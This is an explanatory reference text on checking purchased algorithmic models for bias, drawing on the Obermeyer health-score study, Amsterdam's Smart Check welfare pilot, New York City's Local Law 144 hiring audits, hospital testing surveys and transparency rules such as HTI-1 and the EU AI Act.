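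**Label choice.** The unfairness came from using cost as a stand-in for need, which Obermeyer and colleagues call label choice bias. It could arise even if the hospital's cost figures were correct, unlike the label bias in the running example, where the panel's records were wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues say that label choice bias can come from reasonable decisions. Cost is easy to measure, sicker people usually cost more, and saving money was one of the programme's goals. Hiring models can have the same problem if they predict past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings instead of how well people do the job.

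An auditor with fewer records could have reached the opposite conclusion. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those whom the score automatically identified for the programme, so the score selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. A check of selection rates would have suggested that the score favoured Black patients. An auditor with the vendor's outcome data would have compared scores with costs and found almost no disparity. Only independent measures of health, linked to individual scores, revealed the problem, and none of these comparisons required the model's parameters.

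To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. They tested the models on the remaining third. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs these patients generated | Share of all active chronic conditions they had | Share who were Black |
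|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients and identified more of the sickest people, but it made the forecast of cost less accurate.

The study's best-known figure is a rise in the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. To calculate it, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. No hospital could do this in advance, because the calculation used each patient's actual conditions, which a model has to predict. The figure of 26.7 per cent is therefore a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

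Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that chance could easily explain. Using the researchers' illness model to pick the sickest patients within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent. A hospital with good records could therefore reduce the disparity without the vendor's help by using its own model to re-rank patients with similar scores.

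The researchers took no money from the vendor and had no contact with it until they had finished their analysis. The vendor then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and confirmed the result. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The vendor and the researchers then kept the model design but changed the label to a mixture of cost and health, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This repair needed the vendor's cooperation, because only the vendor could retrain the product on its national data.

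The vendor replicated the central finding, which makes it unusually well supported. Illness is also hard to measure, though, because doctors can record a chronic condition only in patients they see. If Black patients were more likely to go undiagnosed, the true disparity was even larger.

### A model that a city built for itself

Amsterdam's experience is a useful test of whether limited control over training is the main obstacle to fairness, because the city built its own model. In 2019, it began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate for errors. The city chose the data, features, objective and cutoff, and made fairness an explicit aim.

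The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using an algorithm whose predictions people can easily inspect. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city also took advice from the consulting firm Deloitte and from a council that included welfare recipients. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 called on it to abandon the project.

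The training labels were a weakness. They recorded whether caseworkers had judged an application "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people on welfare.

The city also had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model, and some of the results conflicted.

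| Share of applicants | Dutch nationality | Other nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a disadvantage for applicants without Dutch nationality. The last row shows a disadvantage for Dutch applicants, because a larger share of the flags they received were mistakes. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

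It then tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and had investigators re-examine the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. A buyer could rarely arrange such a careful test. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes and found a different bias: they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

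The developers reweighted the training data, using essentially the method described earlier, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Lighthouse Reports later found that the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't looked at, had grown. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality wouldn't protect people with other combinations of characteristics, such as migrant women.

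In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the disparities had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

The city's own account, on its research platform openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It states that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists had their own figures from the city, so the disagreement about performance is hard for outsiders to resolve.

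"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the results on bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11 per cent of women and 9 per cent of men. That is a relative difference of 22 per cent, but the gap of 2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3 points. If the real rates were close to these, chance could explain the difference. The model had learned from data in which most cases deserved investigation, so its cutoff was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which is the likely reason it flagged so many for investigation. The city could have raised the cutoff, but that might not have fixed the disparities.

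The official in charge stopped the pilot in November 2023 because Amsterdam couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. The model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, still includes the claim, made for the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process does on almost all sensitive characteristics.

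Control over training helped Amsterdam, which could remove features, reweight data, run a safe trial and compare the model with the process it would replace. But the city still had to rely on subjective labels from past investigations, and its test results did not carry over to new applicants. A buyer would have had both problems too. Obermeyer and colleagues' repair worked better partly because they could check a new label against laboratory results and diagnoses, while Amsterdam had no comparable independent record of which applications were really wrong.

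European data protection law prevented the city from giving journalists individual records from the tests and the pilot. Lighthouse Reports therefore wrote code that city staff ran on the real data and that returned only totals for each group. This let the journalists compare the model before and after reweighting. They had to trust the city to run the code honestly. They saw no sign that it hadn't, but the city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results differed slightly from those it had published.

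### How these cases came to light

These seven cases can't show how often bought models are unfair, because they aren't a representative sample. Journalists tend to investigate systems they already suspect, and open-records laws make it easier to get information from public bodies than from private companies. Three of the seven models are Dutch. Audits that found nothing, or that failed because nobody would share data, are less likely to attract attention.

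The cases also don't measure the benefit of access, because each auditor studied a different model. Rotterdam's model might have been worse than France's, or its auditors might have been able to see more. To separate those explanations, several auditors would need to examine the same model with different levels of access, as they do in simulations.

The health score is a single case, but it is well documented and enough to show that a model can be equally accurate for two groups on the outcome its vendor chose and still treat one of them unfairly. A hospital that asked its vendor only for accuracy by race would have received reassuring figures that could all have been correct.

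## How employers and hospitals check the models they buy

Most buyers will never have journalists or university researchers examine the models they use. Their own checks depend on what the law requires, what they can afford and what vendors will share. The best evidence about employers comes from New York City, which since July 2023 has required them to publish a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools, while the best evidence about hospitals comes from surveys.

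### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $500 for the first and up to $1,500 for each later one.

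The employer is responsible for the bias audit even though the vendor trained the model and often holds the records. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says that the vendor "is not responsible for a bias audit of the tool". A vendor may commission an audit and share it with its customers, but a customer that relies on an outdated audit breaks the law. According to *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), the city made employers responsible mainly because few vendors are based in its jurisdiction.

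The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose the employer in the running example ranks applicants by a total in which the model's score counts for 40 per cent, a recruiter's rating for 35 and a skills test for 25. The employer needs an audit because the model's score has the most weight. It could avoid the audit by weighting the score and the rating at 37.5 per cent each and never letting the score overrule anyone, even though the model would still affect the same applicants in almost the same way.

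For a covered tool, the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of the two. The law doesn't ask for error rates, so the auditor needs no record of who was qualified. It also leaves out age and disability. The city's rules include a worked example, in which a vendor supplies records from several employers. These are five of its 14 combined categories:

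| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 15 | 46.9% | 0.898 |
| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 0.878 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The last ratio is the only one of the 14 below four-fifths, and it is based on just 17 women. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which here means 51 people or fewer. The last three rows of the table fall under that limit, including the one with the ratio below four-fifths. The auditor must still explain each omission and publish the category's size and selection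 rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

The ratios exclude applicants whose sex or race is unknown. There are 250 of them in the example, and the auditor only has to report that number. The department doesn't allow auditors to infer the missing information, so they can't use the methods based on names and addresses described earlier.

### Whose records the auditor may use

The rules call records of a tool's real use "historical data" and any other data "test data". The kind an employer may rely on depends on how much it has used the tool.

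| Employer's situation | Its own records alone | Records pooled with other employers' | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | None exist | Allowed | Allowed |
| Has used it, but has too few records for a "statistically significant" audit | Not enough | Allowed if the employer adds its own | Allowed |
| Has used it and has enough records | Allowed | Allowed if the employer adds its own | Not allowed |

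A first-time buyer can therefore meet the requirement without anyone testing the tool on its own applicants. Even later, the rules set no minimum for the employer's share of the pooled records. An employer that adds 50 records to a pool of 50,000 can publish a result based almost entirely on other companies' applicants. The department lets the auditor decide how many records are enough and has set no standards for test data.

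The companies in a pool don't have to be hiring for the same type of job either. Pooling can hide disparities, as in the earlier example of a law firm and a retailer, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found this on a large scale. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that the study covered 4 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor's software. The researchers calculated impact ratios separately for each position and found that 26 per cent of Black applicants and 15 per cent of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the tool's results for their group fell short of the four-fifths threshold. If the tool had advanced those groups at the same rate as the most favoured one, about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward.

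This did not show in the combined figures. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gave Dunham the example of a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so the averages look balanced. The vendor was pymetrics, whose pre-release tests the Northeastern University researchers had examined. Evidently, a tool can pass a test before release and still fall below the threshold for some jobs once it is in use.

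*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* recommends that auditors measure each position separately, and notes that the city's worked example seems to combine them all. The study had an average of about 2,350 applications per position, but many employers have far fewer. If the 2,000 applications in the running example were spread evenly over ten positions, each position would have 100 applicants from each group, and the margin of error on a selection gap of 8 percentage points would be about 13 points. A small employer would have to choose between a precise average that may hide disparities and separate figures that are too uncertain to use.

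Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to act on an audit's findings. In another of the city's examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with three-quarters of Hispanic men, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

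### Why a missing audit proves little

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for the audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

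| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Most of the sample came from a list of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the figures mainly describe professional jobs.

The search can't show that 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may give it too little weight for the law to apply, as in the example of the 37.5 per cent score. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers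 avoiding the tools because of the law.

An employer whose website seems to have no audit or notice may not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where nobody can find it. Some employers send the notice by email, which the rules allow and a search of websites would miss. Others may have an audit but prefer not to publish it. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, because nobody publishes a list of the employers that use covered tools. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count only the employers that comply.

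An employer with a bad result has a financial reason to hide it. An employer that paid the maximum penalty every day for a year would owe about $547,500, while a published impact ratio below 0.8 could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The researchers know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

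Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in 13 different published audit reports, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors in the interviews said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Auditors may see an unusual selection of tools, and their impressions aren't measurements. But if employers publish mainly good results, the public audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

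### Getting records from vendors and employers

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023, when the system was new. They found that auditors had little trouble with the calculations but had difficulty getting the records.

The law places no duty on vendors, so an employer and its auditor have to persuade the vendor to cooperate. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party" and said they had to be aggressive to get the data. Others said non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had kept them from records they needed. Auditors often worked through a database or interface that showed only selected data.

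Employers could be just as difficult for auditors to work with. Some shared only a little data at first and provided more once the early results suggested a problem. Some didn't record applicants' sex or ethnicity because they considered it sensitive, then argued that a tool couldn't be biased if nobody had the data. Auditors often guessed people's sex and race from their names, although the city forbids it. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the population is.

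An auditor who depends on others for records can also receive only those that make the model look good. The rules require the employer to describe the source of the data but give little guidance on how to choose it. One auditor admitted that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviews don't show how often this happens.

The same auditor objected to comparing every group with whichever group has the highest rate. Analysts usually choose the comparison group before looking at the data. Under the city's formula, the choice depends on the measured rates, so chance tends to lower the other groups' impact ratios when groups are small. For example, a tool might select exactly 40 per cent of people in each of 14 combined categories in the long run, and an audit might cover 100 people in each. Through luck alone, the highest measured rate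 would typically be about 48 per cent and the lowest about 32 per cent. The lowest group's impact ratio would then be about 0.66, despite the equal long-run rates.

Groves and colleagues also found disagreement about who counts as an independent auditor. Some employers had another department do the audit, although the rules exclude anyone who works for the employer. Some interviewees both audited companies and sold them advice on fixing the problems, while others thought an auditor should never give advice. The people who agreed to an interview may not be typical, since the researchers sent 42 invitations and not every firm with published audits took part.

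### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and job. Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had posted an audit. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team has published its data and code.

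Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16 per cent used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the type in the rest. Some of the test data had no clear connection to the tool. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, which would give every group roughly equal results whatever the real tool did. In another, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

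Even when reports used real records, readers often couldn't tell how many came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports on tools from HireVue, a company that sells interview and assessment software, appeared on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, and probably shared some results. Pooling records from several employers could explain this without any wrongdoing. But an airline and a clothing retailer probably differ in their applicants, cutoffs and disparities, so identical figures wouldn't describe both accurately.

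Basic facts were often missing too. The researchers couldn't find the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86 per cent of the audits, and they couldn't find the job in 62 per cent. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which the city's formula makes impossible. The auditors interpreted the comparison group in different ways. Few reports described how much access the auditor had to the tool. Without version numbers, the researchers couldn't tell whether a change between 2023 and 2024 came from the tool or the data. Some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier figures.

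Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits, while Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios out of 386. Most of the difference arises because the first team counted audits and the second counted individual ratios. An audit typically has about 20 ratios. If each had a 3 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, 46 per cent of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Both results are therefore compatible with a small share of low ratios. Some of those will be due to chance in small groups, and others will reflect real disparities. The published tables don't include margins of error, which would help separate the two.

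None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. Of the sets of results with a low ratio, 41 per cent included a group of non-white applicants whose rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The researchers saw no clear pattern in the others.

Missing demographic data is a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants outnumbered the known ones. To show what this could hide, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a group's selection rate could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

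Lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

In the city's own example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 per cent) and 52 per cent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. If all 250 applicants of unknown race were Black, the rate for Black applicants could be between 27 per cent (170/640) and 66 per cent (420/640), depending on how many of the 250 the tool selected. The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

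When the researchers did this for the published audits, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent. That calculation still allows for the worst possible selection decisions among the unknown applicants, so it doesn't mean that 28 per cent of the ratios were actually below 0.8. An auditor who has the tool's decisions could narrow the range considerably by reporting what share of the unknown applicants the tool selected. The law doesn't require this figure, although it would take almost no effort to calculate.

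Some auditors and vendors drew much stronger conclusions than these data allow. One vendor wrote that an audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any standard.

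### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the review in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and so may benefit from stricter enforcement.

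The department relied mainly on complaints but received very few. To find out why, the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline posing as complainants. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of these calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even if the helpline worked, applicants might rarely complain, because those who have seen neither a notice nor an audit have little reason to suspect that an employer is using a tool.

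The department had also reviewed 32 companies, all from lists of employers with published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which nobody had fully investigated. These involved the quality of the audits, the data, the auditors' independence and the way companies had posted the results. Neither review covered employers that had published no audits. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department had made little use of the city's technology office, although it knew it lacked technical expertise of its own.

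The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it would not study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations nobody has complained about, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These steps are the most likely to reveal employers that use a covered tool without an audit.

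Enforcement may have become more likely since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November alert to clients, reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. His priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions, and the firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

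New York City's agencies also buy AI tools, and the city has similar difficulty finding out which ones they use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to declare their own AI tools. The city's yearly list reached a record length in March 2026, which could mean that agencies are using more tools or declaring more of them. If an agency leaves a tool off the list, officials elsewhere in the city may not know to check it.

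### How often hospitals test

Many hospitals don't test the models they use, although they have more data on outcomes than most employers. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey of American hospitals. Of those that used predictive models, 61 per cent had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44 per cent had tested them for bias. At least 17 per cent therefore tested for accuracy but not for bias, even though both tests can use the same predictions and outcomes. To test for bias as well, a hospital would add each patient's group to the data and compare the results between groups.

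Figures like these depend on what a survey counts. For example, 100 hospitals might use ten models each, with 50 hospitals testing every model, 30 testing only one and 20 testing none. Then 80 per cent of the hospitals have tested at least one model, 50 per cent have tested most or all of them, and 53 per cent of the models have been tested. The first figure includes 30 hospitals that each use nine untested models, so a patient there could still be affected by an untested model. The surveys also rely on hospitals' own answers, and "tested for bias" could mean anything from one comparison between men and women to a full study with independent measures of health.

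Hospitals that built their own models tested more often than those that didn't. This may be because building a model gives a hospital the data, staff and habits it needs for testing, while a buyer may assume that the vendor has already tested the model. But it may also be because richer hospitals can afford both to build models and to test them. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins, and those in larger health systems, were also more likely to test.

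Money alone could produce a large difference. Suppose 70 per cent of rich hospitals and 30 per cent of poor ones test their models, whether or not they build any themselves.

| | Build their own models | Only buy models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rich hospitals | 60, of which 42 test | 40, of which 28 test |
| 100 poor hospitals | 20, of which 6 test | 80, of which 24 test |
| All | 48 of 80 test (60%) | 52 of 120 test (43%) |

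In this example, building a model has no effect on testing, yet hospitals that build are 17 percentage points more likely to test. Comparing hospitals with similar finances would help, although hospitals with the same income can still differ in their staff and priorities. It would be better to study hospitals that both build and buy models, and see whether they test their own more often than vendors' models. Each of these hospitals has the same budget and analysts for both kinds of model, so money couldn't easily explain a difference.

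The best remedy depends on why buyers don't test. If vendors withhold the information buyers need, requiring vendors to disclose it should lead to more testing. If small hospitals lack analysts, no one there will read the vendor's documents, and the hospitals would gain more from sharing staff or having a larger hospital run the tests on their patients' records. In either case, hospitals that don't test can miss racial gaps like those in the readmission study described earlier, which they could find using only their own records and the model's outputs.

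## What documentation and law entitle a checker to see

An employer or hospital testing a model it bought depends on the vendor's documents for information its own records don't contain, such as what the vendor trained the model to predict and whose data it used. Vendors write some of these documents voluntarily and others because the law requires them, but regulators have stronger legal rights than buyers to look inside a model.

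### Datasheets, model cards and audit cards

A datasheet describes a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which lists questions for whoever created the data: why they collected it, which people it covers, who labelled it, what they removed and which uses would be unsuitable. A model card describes a finished model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers state the intended use and report test results separately for each group and for combinations of groups, such as older women.

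An audit card describes a completed check. Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed it in *Audit Cards* (2025) after finding that most evaluation reports they examined left out important context, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest and how much access they had. The card covers these points, along with what the auditors tested, how they tested it and who reviewed their work.

The table shows what the employer in the running example could learn from complete versions of these documents.

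| Question about the hiring model | Where to look | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Did the training data include enough people from Group B? | Datasheet | Whether the vendor used all those records |
| Who decided which past applicants were "qualified"? | Datasheet | How often they were wrong |
| Do the model's results differ between groups? | Model card | Whether the gap would be the same for this employer's applicants |
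| Has an independent auditor tested the model? | Audit card | Whether the vendor has changed the model since |
| Could the vendor have built a less discriminatory model? | None of these | Almost everything, without a record of the models the vendor discarded |

Incomplete documentation is much less useful. If a model card gives true positive rates of 0.70 and 0.65 for two groups but not the number of people tested, an employer checking the model can't tell whether the gap is due to chance. *TechOps* (2025), which offers templates for the documents that European law requires, argues that earlier templates lack enough detail about how developers design, build and monitor a system.

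### Why a statement about training data isn't proof

Suppose the vendor collected 50,000 applications, 30,000 from Group A and 20,000 from Group B. It then dropped every application without a recruiter's verdict, which removed a tenth of Group A's and half of Group B's. That left 27,000 applications from Group A and 10,000 from Group B to train the model. A datasheet that gave Group B's share as 40 per cent would be correct for the collected data, but Group B made up only 27 per cent of the training data.

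The vendor may not know the full answer. If it built its product on another company's language model, it can describe the applications it added but perhaps not the text used to train the original model.

Even if the vendor handed over a dataset, that wouldn't prove the model was trained on it. An auditor could train a new model on the same records and compare the two, but training is often partly random, so even an honest vendor's model might not match unless the vendor had recorded every setting and random number. A cryptographic proof of training would link the model to the data, if the vendor agreed to produce one. Otherwise the buyer has to rely on the vendor's word, perhaps backed by a contract with financial penalties for false statements.

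### How much model developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the best-known count of disclosures by companies that build large general-purpose models, which other vendors may use in hiring or hospital products. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data and the computing power used for training.

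According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the top group of companies scored around 75 on the index, the middle group around 35 and the lowest around 15. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

The average could have fallen even if the same companies didn't publish less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several of its 100 indicators stricter and scored 13 companies, four for the first time. If those four had averaged 15, the other nine would have averaged about 51, so adding the new companies could alone account for more than half of the drop.

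The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether its model is fair. A company that fully described a badly unbalanced dataset would earn credit for the disclosure. The low scores on training data matter most to a buyer, because a vendor of hiring software can't pass on information that its own supplier has withheld.

European rules may not help a hiring vendor much in finding out how well a model's training data represents the groups that an employer needs to compare. *TechOps* describes the European Commission's template for general-purpose models as a concise overview of where the data came from and which main collections the developer used, and the vendor couldn't judge representation from a list of collections.

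### The American rule for hospital software

American hospitals have a more specific right to information. A rule the federal health department finalised in late 2023 requires developers of certified health software to describe their predictive tools under standard headings, called source attributes. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 of these attributes and calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

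HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the attributes, including who developed and funded the tool, its intended and unsuitable uses, descriptions of the training and test data, and whether it uses particular data on demographics or social circumstances. Developers had until the end of 2024 to provide this information in plain language and let hospital staff open it from within the software.

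Certification is voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that more than 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based doctors use certified software. The rule can therefore reach most hospitals, including small ones that couldn't have negotiated for the information themselves.

The rule requires developers to describe their tools but does not require the tools to be fair, and it covers only tools that a developer supplies as part of its certified software. If a hospital's record system includes a model that predicts infections, and the hospital separately buys a readmission model from a start-up, the record system's developer must describe only the infection model. C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) indicates that this is so even if the hospital's staff see the start-up's predictions within the certified software.

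The government now wants to abolish the requirement. The responsible agency, ONC, has proposed a rule that would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, including "fully" removing what it calls the AI model card requirements (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The agency argues that the overall package would cut costs and that some of the criteria duplicate other rules or impede innovation. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label in a letter about the proposal.

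The plan was still a proposal in early August 2026, according to The Regulatory Review. If the agency adopts it, hospitals will have to ask for the same information in their contracts. The change would probably hurt hospitals with little bargaining power the most.

### Who sees what under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives different people different levels of access. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, schools, lenders and public agencies use to make decisions about people. The Act calls the vendor the "provider". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026.

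| Who is checking | What they may see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Instructions for use | Results by group and details of the data only "when appropriate" |
| Assessment body, where the Act requires one | Technical file, plus the training, validation and test data | Model parameters only as a last resort |
| Market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act | Technical file, plus the same data | Source code only if other checks have failed |
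| Equality body | Information and documents that exist because of the Act, through the market surveillance authority | Only what it needs for its own legal duties |

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a vendor's instructions to the deployer must include the system's purpose, its accuracy and any known circumstances in which it might threaten people's rights. Where relevant, the vendor must also explain how to collect and store the system's logs, which could help an employer keep the scores it needs for its own audit.

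The two most useful items for a fairness check are results for particular groups and information about the training data, but the vendor has to provide these only "when appropriate". In the running example, a vendor could report that its model agrees with the recruiters' panel 80 per cent of the time and give no separate figures for Groups A and B. A regulator might well object, since group results seem appropriate for a hiring tool. But the vendor first decides whether to provide them, and the employer may not know that the figures exist.

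The **technical file** contains much of the information that the instructions leave out. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, it must describe what the vendor designed the system to optimise, which trade-offs the vendor made, and where the training data came from. However, the file is meant to help regulators and assessment bodies check that the system complies with the Act, and the vendor doesn't have to give it to an employer that only uses the product.

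A "notified body" is the EU AI Act's term for an independent organisation that certifies products. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant to its work. It can require the vendor to run more tests, and must run its own if it isn't satisfied with the vendor's. If the training data doesn't meet the Act's requirements, the vendor has to retrain the system before applying again.

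Access to the model itself is harder to get. An assessment body must first exhaust all other reasonable ways of checking the system, then give reasons for its request. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply. The simulated audits suggest that requiring other checks first works better for measuring a fairness gap than for detecting substituted answers, because the body may have no reason to doubt the answers until it has inspected the model.

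**Regulators.** Market surveillance authorities have similar access to documents and data. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, they can also demand the source code if they need it to judge whether a system complies and tests based on the vendor's data and documents have proved insufficient. They must keep what they learn confidential.

Equality bodies, which enforce discrimination law, can ask these authorities for documents. If the authority doesn't have a document, it must request it from the vendor or deployer where necessary. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025) explains how to use such powers. In the childcare benefits case, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only summary tables and could have learned much more from a technical file.

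### Which systems vendors may assess themselves

The assessment body's extensive powers don't apply to most of the systems in this reference. Under the European Commission's *Article 43* page, vendors assess their own systems in seven of the Act's eight categories of stand-alone high-risk use. These seven include employment, education, credit scoring and public benefits. The eighth is biometric systems, such as facial recognition, some of which need an outside assessment.

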